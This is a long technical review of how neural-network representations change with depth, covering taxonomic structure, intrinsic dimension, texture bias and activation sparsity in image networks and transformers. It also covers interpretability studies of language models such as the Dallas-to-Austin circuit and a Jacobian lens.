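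The groups of images that ResNet-152 separates form a taxonomic hierarchy, from general to specific, and become rarer with depth. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures show animals, while each of the 300 classes makes up 0.33% of the sample. In the renormalisation account of Caputo and colleagues, deeper layers instead lose specific features and keep broad ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because ResNet-152 keeps the broad division even in its last layer, where animals and artefacts still lie mostly on different sides and related dog breeds lie close together. The task also matters, since this network was trained to separate narrow classes. Finally, a layer can place all animals near one another without having a unit that is active only on animals, so a group of similar images is not a feature in the sense used so far.

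The early split between animals and artefacts was also very imprecise. The peaks at layer 142 scored 0.22 for this division, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

How abrupt the transition looks depends partly on the measure. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by calculating how similar each pair of images is within each layer, and then how well the two sets of similarities agree. With linear CKA, agreement with the output layer rises steadily from the early layers on. Doimo and colleagues explain that linear CKA already registers the broad categories, while their own measure changes only when an image's closest neighbours do. The transition was also sharp for ImageNet but not for simpler image collections with ten classes.

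### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a layer is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe its set of representations. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it takes up three-dimensional space. You can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between points, because if you double the distance from a point, you find twice as many neighbours on a line and four times as many on a sheet.

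Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's representations, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe them. It was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units. It first rose with depth and then fell in the final layers, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted the network's accuracy on new images. They did not find this rise and fall in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, so it reflects something the networks had learned.

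The fall in dimension probably means that late layers discard variation that doesn't matter for the task. The rise is harder to interpret. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), the paper on the Random Hierarchy Model, argues that it may be an artifact of the measurement. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, a limited sample of points looks like a line, and the estimated dimension is close to one. A layer that shrinks this coordinate will then appear to add dimensions. Overall brightness could be such a coordinate in photographs. In ResNet-152, the split between light and dark images had disappeared by layer 34, about where the dimension peaked. On the artificial data of the Random Hierarchy Model, the dimension fell steadily with depth.

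The dimension of representations can fall without features becoming rarer. For example, a layer whose representations need only two coordinates could have both active on every image.

### Texture and small patches

A network might also get the right answer without recognising whole objects. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, and 31.2% for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the network with the curve and car circuits usually chose the texture when it conflicted with the shape.

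Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit depends only on a small patch of the image. They trained and tested each network on ordinary ImageNet, and again on a version with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

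| Network | Largest patch | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises whole objects, because patches of 33 pixels are nearly enough to achieve it. But the last column shows that the same architecture can use larger structures when the task requires them. Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22% to 81%.

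Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to making networks choose between conflicting cues, because a network that used both shape and texture but gave texture slightly more weight could pick texture nearly every time. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much networks and people relied on each. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, but modern training methods or newer architectures, including vision transformers, greatly reduced this reliance. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

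I think the 2025 result fits the circuits better than either extreme. Wheels and curves are local shapes, and a network can detect them without checking the outline of the whole object. This dispute is about the upper end of the part-whole hierarchy and has little bearing on density, since a detector for elephant skin could fire just as rarely as a detector for elephants.

### Transformers and whole objects

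A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so even its first layer can combine distant parts of the picture. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used CKA to measure how similar every pair of layers was in vision transformers and in ResNets. The ResNets had clear stages, with low similarity between early and late layers, while early and late layers in the vision transformers were much more alike.

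This is evidence against the idea that every image network passes through distinct stages, but weaker evidence against a hierarchy of features. The transformer's residual stream makes similarity between layers likely even if each layer adds something new, although it can't be the whole explanation because ResNets also add updates to a running total. The ResNet-152 results also show that linear CKA can change gradually while an image's nearest neighbours change almost completely.

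Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) propose a more radical alternative from neuroscience in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*. In their theory, columns of cortex less than a millimetre wide learn models of whole objects at every level, by combining sensory input with information about how the sensor is moving. Connections between levels then link objects to the larger objects that contain them, such as a wheel to a car. As evidence, they point out that higher visual areas also receive direct sensory input and that columns throughout the cortex have a motor output, so the areas could work in parallel.

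This theory still involves a part-whole hierarchy, but with complete objects at the bottom instead of edges. It describes brains with moving sensors, so it gives little reason to expect whole objects in the early layers of a convolutional network. A first-layer unit in Zeiler and Fergus's network receives a patch 7 pixels wide from a still image and cannot move to other parts of it.

### Recent studies of large vision models

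Newer work mostly looks for directions instead of labelling neurons. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned from unlabelled images, and obtained 32,000 concepts. They then examined which concepts mattered for different tasks:

- For recognising objects, each ImageNet class tended to have two main concepts. One was active on the object, and the other was active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object was present.
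- For dividing an image into regions, the main concepts were active along the outlines of objects.
- For judging distance, they responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in the fineness of texture.

Hundreds of other concepts were active only on register tokens, extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch. These concepts represented properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

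The density of the "everywhere except" concepts differs greatly depending on whether it is measured over images or patches. If rabbits appear in 0.1% of images and fill 30% of each of those images, the concept for "not the rabbit, but there is a rabbit" is active on only 0.1% of images, but on 70% of the patches in those images. Older methods can also mislabel such concepts. Network Dissection would match this one to the background, although it depends on the rabbit.

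The DINOv2 study used a single dictionary and did not compare layers, so it cannot show the order in which these concepts arise. The same is true of work on a newer model, DINOv3, by the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions that are active together, with only a few blocks active at once. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, few blocks made effective use of more than four. Within a block for arches, for example, the position changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top.

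They also re-examined the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Individual neurons and sparse autoencoder latents each cover a narrow range of orientations, but one block covers the full circle. The density of an early-layer feature therefore depends on whether we count detectors or blocks. If curves appear at 8% of image positions, spread evenly over eight orientations, eight separate detectors would each have a density of 1%, while a single "curve" block would have a density of 8%.

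## Does measured activity become sparser with depth?

In convolutional and fully connected image networks, later layers usually have a larger share of inactive neurons than early ones. Transformers mostly don't follow this pattern. The sparsest layers are in the middle of some transformers and at the beginning and end of others. Many of these measurements come from engineers, who count zeros because a computer can compress them or skip multiplying by them.

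### Image networks

Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How Far Can We Go Without Convolution*, trained two fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. One network had layers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 neurons, and the other had three layers of 2,000. In both, the share of zero activations rose with depth. The second network is the better test because its layers all have the same width, and wider layers tend to be sparser.

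In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) measured the share of nonzero activations in each layer of AlexNet throughout training, using the same 50 images each time. In the first convolutional layer, the share stayed within two percentage points of 50%. Later layers were generally sparser, and the fully connected layers at the end were much sparser than the convolutional ones. Five other image networks behaved similarly, including GoogLeNet, which contains the curve and car circuits. Averaged over all six networks and all of training, 62% of activations were zero.

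Rhu and colleagues counted each position of a filter as a separate neuron. If they had instead counted a filter as active whenever it responded anywhere in the image, the early filters would probably have had densities near 100%, and the fall with depth would have looked steeper.

Rhu and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this, which matches the standard picture. They suggest that early layers respond to edges and colours that occur in every class, while later layers respond to features of particular classes and so are inactive on most images.

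The trend is less smooth in ResNets. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found that layers near the output of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were sparser than layers near the input. But density went up and down along the way in ResNet-50, which has four stages, each made of several three-layer blocks. Density in the first layer of each block fell within a stage and jumped up at the start of the next, while density in the third layer tended to rise slightly within a stage and then jump down. Comparing only a few layers could therefore show density either rising or falling with depth.

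### Transformers with ReLU

Each transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network, or MLP. It expands a token's representation into many hidden neurons, applies the function f, and compresses the result back into the residual stream. Researchers count zeros among the hidden neurons because the residual stream has hardly any.

Li and colleagues trained T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers, on a large collection of web text. About half of the hidden neurons were active before training, but afterwards an average of only 2.7% were active on each token, or about 83 of the 3,072 in a layer. The sparsest layer had 1.1% active and the densest 12.0%. In the text and image transformers they tested, the first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle layers. They also compared a vision transformer trained on the smaller version of ImageNet with the ResNets, which were sparsest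 near the output, so the pattern in the last layers may depend on the training data.

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) studied a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons were active on each token and how many were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first count by the second gives the average density of the neurons the layer uses.

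| Layer | Active on one token | Active at least once in the batch | Average density of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 5 (last) | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

When all neurons are counted, activations are sparser in the first layer than in the next three, contrary to the standard picture of activity becoming sparser with depth. But most first-layer neurons were never active in the batch, and the few others fired often. Among neurons that were active at least once, density falls about tenfold from the first layer to the last. This is the strongest sign of the standard trend in any of the language models discussed here, and it only appears when the unused neurons are left out.

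Other models may not have a first layer that uses so few of its neurons. Li and colleagues found that every neuron in the first layer of a T5-Base model was active at least once, and 99% were active on more than 1% of tokens. That layer is less than a tenth as wide as the sparse first layer, and Wild and Anderson found that narrower models used a larger share of their neurons. Sparse use also isn't unique to the first layer, since layer 6 of a 14-layer model they trained used very few of its neurons too.

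The layers of the six-layer model also became sparse at different times. The share of neurons active on each token fell first in the last layer, then in the one before it, and so on in roughly reverse order. Layer 0 later changed direction, using fewer and fewer neurons overall but activating the remaining ones on more tokens. In AlexNet, by contrast, density dropped quickly at the start of training in every convolutional layer except the first, then slowly rose as accuracy improved.

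Wild and Anderson suggest that layer 0 is closer to a continuous code, in which a few neurons are usually on and their exact values carry the information, and that the last two layers are closer to a binary code, in which which neurons are on carries the information. This resembles the claim that late features are more like symbols, but the evidence shows only how often neurons are active, not whether their values cluster around "on" and "off".

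### Language models without exact zeros

Most current language models don't use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, which Qwen3 and Llama 3 both use. It computes two lists of hidden values from the input x and multiplies them entry by entry (⊙):

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

The W's are tables of weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). A ReLU gives 0 for any negative z, but SiLU gives about −0.03 for z = −5 and about −0.27 for z = −1. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that such smooth functions allow finer control of a neuron's response but do not produce strict sparsity. Researchers therefore have to decide which small values count as zero.

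Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, based this decision on the model's performance:

1. Choose a fraction p, and in each list of activations keep the largest ones, ignoring signs, until they make up at least p of the total.
2. Set the rest to zero and test the model.
3. Find the largest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They call this the critical sparsity.

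For example, suppose ten activations have sizes 10, 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 20. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three and sets the other seven to zero, so the sparsity is 70%.

Measured sparsity showed no general rise with depth. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only 8 of them for each token. The average critical sparsity within these experts stayed roughly stable from layer to layer. Using only 8 of the 128 experts is also a kind of sparsity, but the designers fixed that number in advance, so it isn't evidence of a learned trend.

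LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes, had a critical sparsity of around 80% on a programming test. Its middle layers were slightly less sparse than its earliest and latest layers, which is the opposite of the pattern in T5.

These figures mean that LLaDA can do without the smallest 80% of its activations on that test, not that 80% of its neurons are off. The share depends on the test, and ranged from about 51% to 83% across LLaDA's tasks. Larger models also tended to tolerate more zeros. Because LLaDA's layers all used the same p, its layer-by-layer figures show how concentrated the activations are in each layer, not how many zeros each layer could tolerate by itself.

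### Activity and contributions to the output

An active neuron may have no effect on the network's answer. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both activity and effect in ResNet-50, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main method gradually changes a baseline input into the photograph and adds up how much of the change in the top answer's score passes through each filter.

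They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for n values x₁ to xₙ is

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

The index H is 0 if all values have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. If 25 of 100 filters are equally active and the rest are silent, H is (10 − 5)/9 ≈ 0.56. The index needs no cut-off, but it also rises when a few active filters become much stronger than the others, even if no filter switches off.

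Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer that Melander and colleagues examined, and they became sparser with depth. This is good evidence that fewer filters affect the answer in later layers, but not that fewer are active. Some of the increase in sparsity probably reflects distance from the output, since an early edge filter can affect a particular class's score through many later filters, while a late filter has a short path to it.

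The results for ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer, are harder to interpret because Melander and colleagues call the trend in sparsity an "inverted U" but describe sparsity that first falls and later rises. That is an upright U, though the label would be right for density. On either reading, sparsity does not rise steadily with depth. Among the hidden neurons of the MLPs, sparsity came close to its maximum near the end of the network and then dropped in the final layer.

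The table brings these results together.

| Network | What the researchers measured | Does sparsity rise with depth? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | Zeros | Yes | Lin and colleagues |
| AlexNet and five other image networks | Zeros | Generally, but pooling layers reverse it locally | Rhu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Zeros | Generally, with jumps between stages | Li and colleagues |
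| ResNet-50 | Hoyer index of contributions | Yes | Melander and colleagues |
| T5-Base | Zeros | No, the middle layers are sparsest | Li and colleagues |
| Six-layer ReLU transformer | Zeros for each token | No, it falls at first and is highest in the last two layers | Wild and Anderson |
| Same transformer | Density of neurons in use | Broadly yes | Calculated from Wild and Anderson |
| ViT-B | Hoyer index of activations and contributions | Not steadily, and the description is inconsistent | Melander and colleagues |
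| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Critical sparsity | No, it is roughly flat | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| LLaDA-8B | Critical sparsity | No, it is lowest in the middle | Szatkowski and colleagues |

### Other causes of sparsity

Small shifts in a neuron's input can change its density a lot. Lin and colleagues point out that a sum of many inputs tends to follow a bell curve, and that the bias moves this curve up or down. If the average sum is zero, a ReLU neuron is active half the time. If the average is one standard deviation below zero, the neuron is active 16% of the time, and at two standard deviations below, 2.3% of the time. By this approximation, the average sums in the densest and sparsest layers of T5-Base, at 12.0% and 1.1% active, differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations. Li and colleagues observed such a shift directly in BERT, another language model, where the average sum started at zero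 and quickly became negative during training.

This also gives a simpler explanation for the 50% density of AlexNet's first layer. A filter that compares neighbouring pixels gives a positive sum about as often as a negative one, so without a threshold it is active at about half of all positions, even where the contrast is too faint to see. The layer had the same density before training, so its density is poor evidence that it had learned to detect patterns that occur everywhere.

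*Dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, made the layers sparser in both of the 2015 networks. Rhu and colleagues used it only in the fully connected layers, which were also the sparsest, so it may account for some of the difference between these and the convolutional layers.

Pooling raises density because it works like the OR in the counting argument. In AlexNet, every pooling layer had a higher density than the layer before it.

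Width matters because convolutional networks usually have more filters in later layers. When Li and colleagues widened ResNet-18, the share of active neurons fell in every layer except the last. Wider transformers also had a smaller share of active neurons, but more active neurons in total. Width can't be the whole explanation, since sparsity also rose with depth in the 2015 network, whose layers were equally wide.

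In Wild and Anderson's model, the number of neurons layer 0 used depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The share active at least once in a batch was 13.3% at the usual peak rate and 37.4% at a third of that rate. At every rate they tried, layer 0 still used a smaller share of its neurons than any other layer did. The method of updating the weights also mattered in ResNets, where Adam made some layers near the output sparser than plain gradient descent did.

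### Sparsity from random data

A network's activity can become sparse even when it has nothing meaningful to learn. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs with completely random labels, and on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the hidden neurons in every layer were active after training. They also trained a network on new random images and labels at every step, so that it could not memorise them. About 10–20% of the neurons in some middle layers were then active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

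They propose that the first steps of training cause much of this sparsity. Suppose that the last hidden layer has activations aⱼ, and that each neuron adds aⱼvⱼ to the output, where vⱼ is a list of random weights. If y is the correct output and the error is ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖², then the error changes with aᵢ at the rate

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y.

If the weights before training are random, average zero, and are uncorrelated between neurons, the second and third terms average zero. The first term is positive for every active neuron, so each one adds noise to the output, and reducing its activation reduces the error on average.

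The proof holds only at the start of training, because the weights soon depend on the correct outputs. It also covers only the last hidden layer, so it can't explain why one layer ends up sparser than another. It would, however, fit Wild and Anderson's finding that the last layer becomes sparse first.

But the random data did change the pattern across layers. With completely random labels, the first five layers of the vision transformer were sparser than with real labels, and the other seven were denser. With random pixels, the first four layers were sparser and the last few were denser. So real data made early layers denser and late layers sparser than random data did, which fits the standard picture. This is better evidence for that picture than the raw number of zeros in any one layer, because the architecture is the same in each comparison. But it comes from a single type of vision transformer,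 and sparsity still did not rise steadily with depth.

### Sparse layers without high-level features

The transformer trained on random pixels had sparse activity in every layer, although its images contained no objects or parts of objects to detect. Even an untrained layer can be sparse. If you give it random weights and lower the biases until the average sum is two standard deviations below zero, each neuron will be active on about 2.3% of inputs, whichever ones happen to match its weights.

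A neuron can also be rarely active but low-level, such as one that responds to a single uncommon word and so needs only one token of input. Finding many rarely active neurons in a layer is therefore not enough to support the explanation that Rhu and colleagues suggest. Researchers also need to check what those neurons respond to.

Melander and colleagues looked for groups of filters whose joint activity or contribution tracked an ImageNet class. In ResNet-50, both the number of contribution groups related to a class and the sparsity of contributions rose with depth. In ViT-B, the link to classes also grew stronger with depth, apart from a slight drop in the MLPs, but sparsity did not rise steadily. It fell in the final MLP layer, although the link to classes remained strong there.

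The Network Dissection study of AlexNet found more object detectors in later layers, although its method gives every unit the same density. Features can therefore become more high-level with depth even when researchers hold density constant.

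## How are features ordered by depth in language models?

An image network receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, almost all of them above zero, whereas a language model receives text as exactly one token from a fixed vocabulary at each position. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the average token appears at 1 in 50,000 positions, a density of 0.002%. A few tokens, such as "the", are far more common, but the average density is already so low that it cannot fall much further in later layers.

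Tokens are also symbols in the strict sense used by LeCun and colleagues, where only whether two symbols are identical matters. "Cat" and "dog" might be tokens 3,797 and 3,290, and those numbers don't show that the words have related meanings. The model first looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and related words can have similar embeddings. So a language model begins with rare symbols and turns them into graded representations, which is roughly the reverse of the standard picture. Later features could still depend on more of the text and describe it more abstractly.

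*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) used sparse coding to describe each layer's activations in four small versions of BERT as combinations of a few learned directions. On Wikipedia abstracts, the embedding layer was the sparsest. Sparsity generally fell with depth, then rose again in the last layers. The researchers suggest that deeper layers detect more high-level features at once, and that the last layers keep only those needed to predict the next token. BERT learns to fill in hidden words instead, but a similar argument applies.

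### Phrases and contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for particular features in the hidden neurons of the MLPs. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Each probe could use at most k neurons, so if a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the property closely.

One study tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all from the open Pythia family. The features included a document's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation.

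In early layers, many neurons each responded to many unrelated n-grams (short runs of tokens). The model represented a phrase such as "social security" by a combination of these neurons. As a simplified example, suppose that three neurons each respond to dozens of phrases, but only "social security" activates all three. A probe that adds their activations can then detect the phrase, although no single neuron could. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million possible sets of three, though sets that overlap too much would interfere with one another. The weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers relied on superposition much more than the rest.

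In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broader context, such as Python code. These features are more abstract than features for phrases and depend on more of the input, but they can be much denser. If 5% of the training tokens are Python, a neuron that is active on only those tokens has a density of 5%, compared with 0.001% for a feature that is active once per occurrence of a phrase found once in 100,000 tokens.

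Rare phrases may also explain why some neurons appear dead. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, most first-layer neurons were never active in a batch of 8,192 tokens. A neuron that responded only to a phrase with a density of 0.001% would be inactive in about 92% of such batches. You would need far more text to tell it apart from a neuron that never activates.

Gurnee and colleagues chose which properties to probe for, so their results aren't a survey of everything the layers represent. A neuron may also match a label only partly. For example, a neuron for French nouns would miss most French tokens, so it would look like a poor detector of French even though nearly every token it picked out would be French. The researchers also say that their methods can't conclusively show that a neuron responds to only one feature.

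They found that representations became sparser on average as models grew. "Sparser" here means that fewer neurons were needed to detect a feature, not that the feature was active less often.

### A high-dimensional phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied whole layers instead of chosen features. They measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in five models: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each model had 32 layers and represented each token with 4,096 numbers. They gave the models 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text, and used only the last token's representation because only it can contain information from all 20 tokens.

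The method compares the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its 2k-th. In d dimensions, the second distance is about 2^(1/d) times the first, so the ratio is about 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below 4,096, and it had a clear peak. In four of the models, the peak started at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

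A rise in estimated dimension can be an artifact, as the paper on the Random Hierarchy Model argued for image networks. The controls make this less likely here. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer, even though the model's weights were the same. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The peak therefore seems to depend on structure that is present in the text and that the model has learned.

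It is harder to show that this structure is abstract. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a sequence's nearest neighbour in one layer was also close to it in another:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in layer B of each sequence's nearest neighbour in layer A)

where N is the number of sequences. A value near 0 means that layer A's neighbours predict layer B's well, and a value near 1 means that they are no help. With 10,000 sequences, an average rank of 2,000 gives Δ = 0.4. Near the peak in dimension, Δ towards the first layer also peaked, so sequences that were neighbours there had been far apart at the start.

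Part of this change is unavoidable. The last token's initial representation contains little besides that token, so two sequences start as neighbours if they end in similar words. Any layer that mixes in the other 19 tokens will change which sequences are neighbours. Classifiers trained on each layer provide stronger evidence. They did poorly on grammar and meaning before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onwards, as did classifiers that judged film reviews and detected toxic comments. Representations from one model's peak could also be used to predict those from another's.

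The models in which the peak began earlier were better at predicting text, but five models are a small sample.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed individual features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". They traced the answer in four steps:

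1. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, with 30 million features across all layers, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. For this prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected other features and the answer.
3. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.
4. They changed the groups of features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

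The token "Dallas" activated features for Dallas, which activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin", which raised the probability of "Austin". A shortcut to the answer worked alongside this two-step route.

The interventions mostly confirmed the route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

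The Texas features behave somewhat like a symbol in a rule, because you can replace them with another state's features and the rest of the calculation still works. In a purely symbolic rule, any name would work equally well, but here some replacements, particularly those that weren't US states, had to be applied more strongly.

In a language model, depth can order the steps of an inference, as well as parts or categories. In this example, the model gets from Dallas to Texas by recalling a fact. It doesn't assemble Texas from features of Dallas, as it might assemble a face from eyes and a mouth, and Dallas isn't a kind of Texas, so the example doesn't fit either of the other hierarchies neatly.

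Some intermediate features also don't depend on the prompt's language. Anthropic reports that asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages activates the same features for smallness and oppositeness. These activate a feature for largeness, which the model translates into the language of the question. Larger models share more of this circuitry between languages.

Lindsey and colleagues say their examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement features copy the original model imperfectly. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

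### Links across many texts

The Dallas example shows how features interact on one prompt. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for relationships that hold across many texts in two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven points in training, and matched latents across those points by whether they were active on the same tokens. A feature's "life history" is how it develops during training, not its path through the layers.

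"Carriers" are latents that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after training began. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger one had 49. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger one were already present by step 1,000 of 143,000.

To find links between features, Stecher and colleagues compared the tokens on which they were active. If Tᵤ and Tᵥ are the sets of tokens that activate features u and v, the main condition for a link from u to v is that

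|Tᵤ ∩ Tᵥ| / |Tᵥ|

exceeds a threshold, so that u is active on a large share of v's tokens. For example, if u is active on 1,000 tokens, v on 200, and both on 180, the share is 90%. In the other direction, it is only 18%. The feature u must also be active more often than v, and the link must reappear in at least 80% of repeated samples.

Both taxonomic and compositional hierarchies can produce such links. An "animal" feature is active wherever a "dog" feature is, and an eye feature is active wherever a feature for complete faces is. To separate the two, Stecher and colleagues called a link taxonomic if its two features shared at least half of their eight most strongly activating tokens, and predictive otherwise. Of the 916 links in the structure around the smaller model's carriers, 99.6% were predictive, so they conclude that this structure is compositional rather than taxonomic.

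This test is too strict to support that conclusion. The top eight tokens for "animal" might be eight different animals, while those for "dog" might be words for dogs, such as "puppy" and "poodle". The two features would then share at most one token, so the test would class the link between them as predictive. It also classed 95.2% of the links outside the carrier structure as predictive. The result shows that linked features rarely respond most strongly to the same tokens, but these features could still form a taxonomy.

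The links also don't establish which features help compute which. By definition, they should run from earlier layers to later ones. But the paper's worked example starts from a layer-8 feature for words such as "Although" and "However" at the start of a sentence, and several features directly below it are in layers 2 and 5. A layer-8 feature cannot help compute a layer-2 feature on the same token.

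The content of the smaller model's carriers did change with depth, although there were few in the later layers.

| Layer | Carriers | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | Word endings, connecting words, fragments of characters |
| 5 | 16 | Legal boilerplate, words for causes, spatial words |
| 8 | 6 | Openings of sentences, words such as "might" |
| 11 | 0 | None, because the autoencoder failed in this layer |

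The easily interpreted carriers seemed to matter little to the model's predictions. Removing all 51 carriers raised the prediction error by 0.90 nats, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Removing only the 32 with clear interpretations raised the error by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, which included character fragments and pieces of markup, raised it by 0.91 nats, though with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 2.55). This study therefore gives little support to the idea that a model relies on a backbone of symbol-like concepts.

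The study by Stecher and colleagues can't show whether density falls with depth either, because it counts only latents that are active on at least 0.5% of tokens. In the smaller model, only 2,408 of roughly 197,000 latents passed this cut-off at the end of training. The authors describe their evidence as correlational and leave open whether the findings extend to other models.

### Why the last layers return to words

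An image classifier can output an abstract category, but a language model has to output a token, so its last layers have to turn abstract features back into particular words or pieces of words. The model chooses a token by multiplying the last layer's representation by a table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. For example, if earlier layers represent the answer as the capital of Texas, later layers still have to produce a representation that gives the token "Austin" the highest score.

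*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces this change in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds the words that a layer's representation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they make a small change to the representation h and calculate how it changes the final representation at the same token and at later ones. The average of this effect over a thousand prompts is a table of numbers, J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary by

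lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the result and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a representation can promote a word in one prompt for unusual reasons. If it raises a word's score by 2 in one context, 1 in another and 0 in a third, its average effect is 1.

In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in its earlier readouts, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, the readout was "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

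Other measurements show the same stages. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens readouts were mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, they often contained words for a topic or an intermediate result, and the top word tended to persist from one token to the next. After that, the lens mostly showed the next token, and the top word changed from token to token again. The lens may work poorly in early layers, so the noise there doesn't prove that those layers lack abstract features.

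The stages also don't line up exactly with the peak in intrinsic dimension, which covered about 20% to 60% of the depth in four of Cheng and colleagues' five models. This could be because the models differ, or because a representation can capture a passage's meaning before it is in a form the model can put into words.

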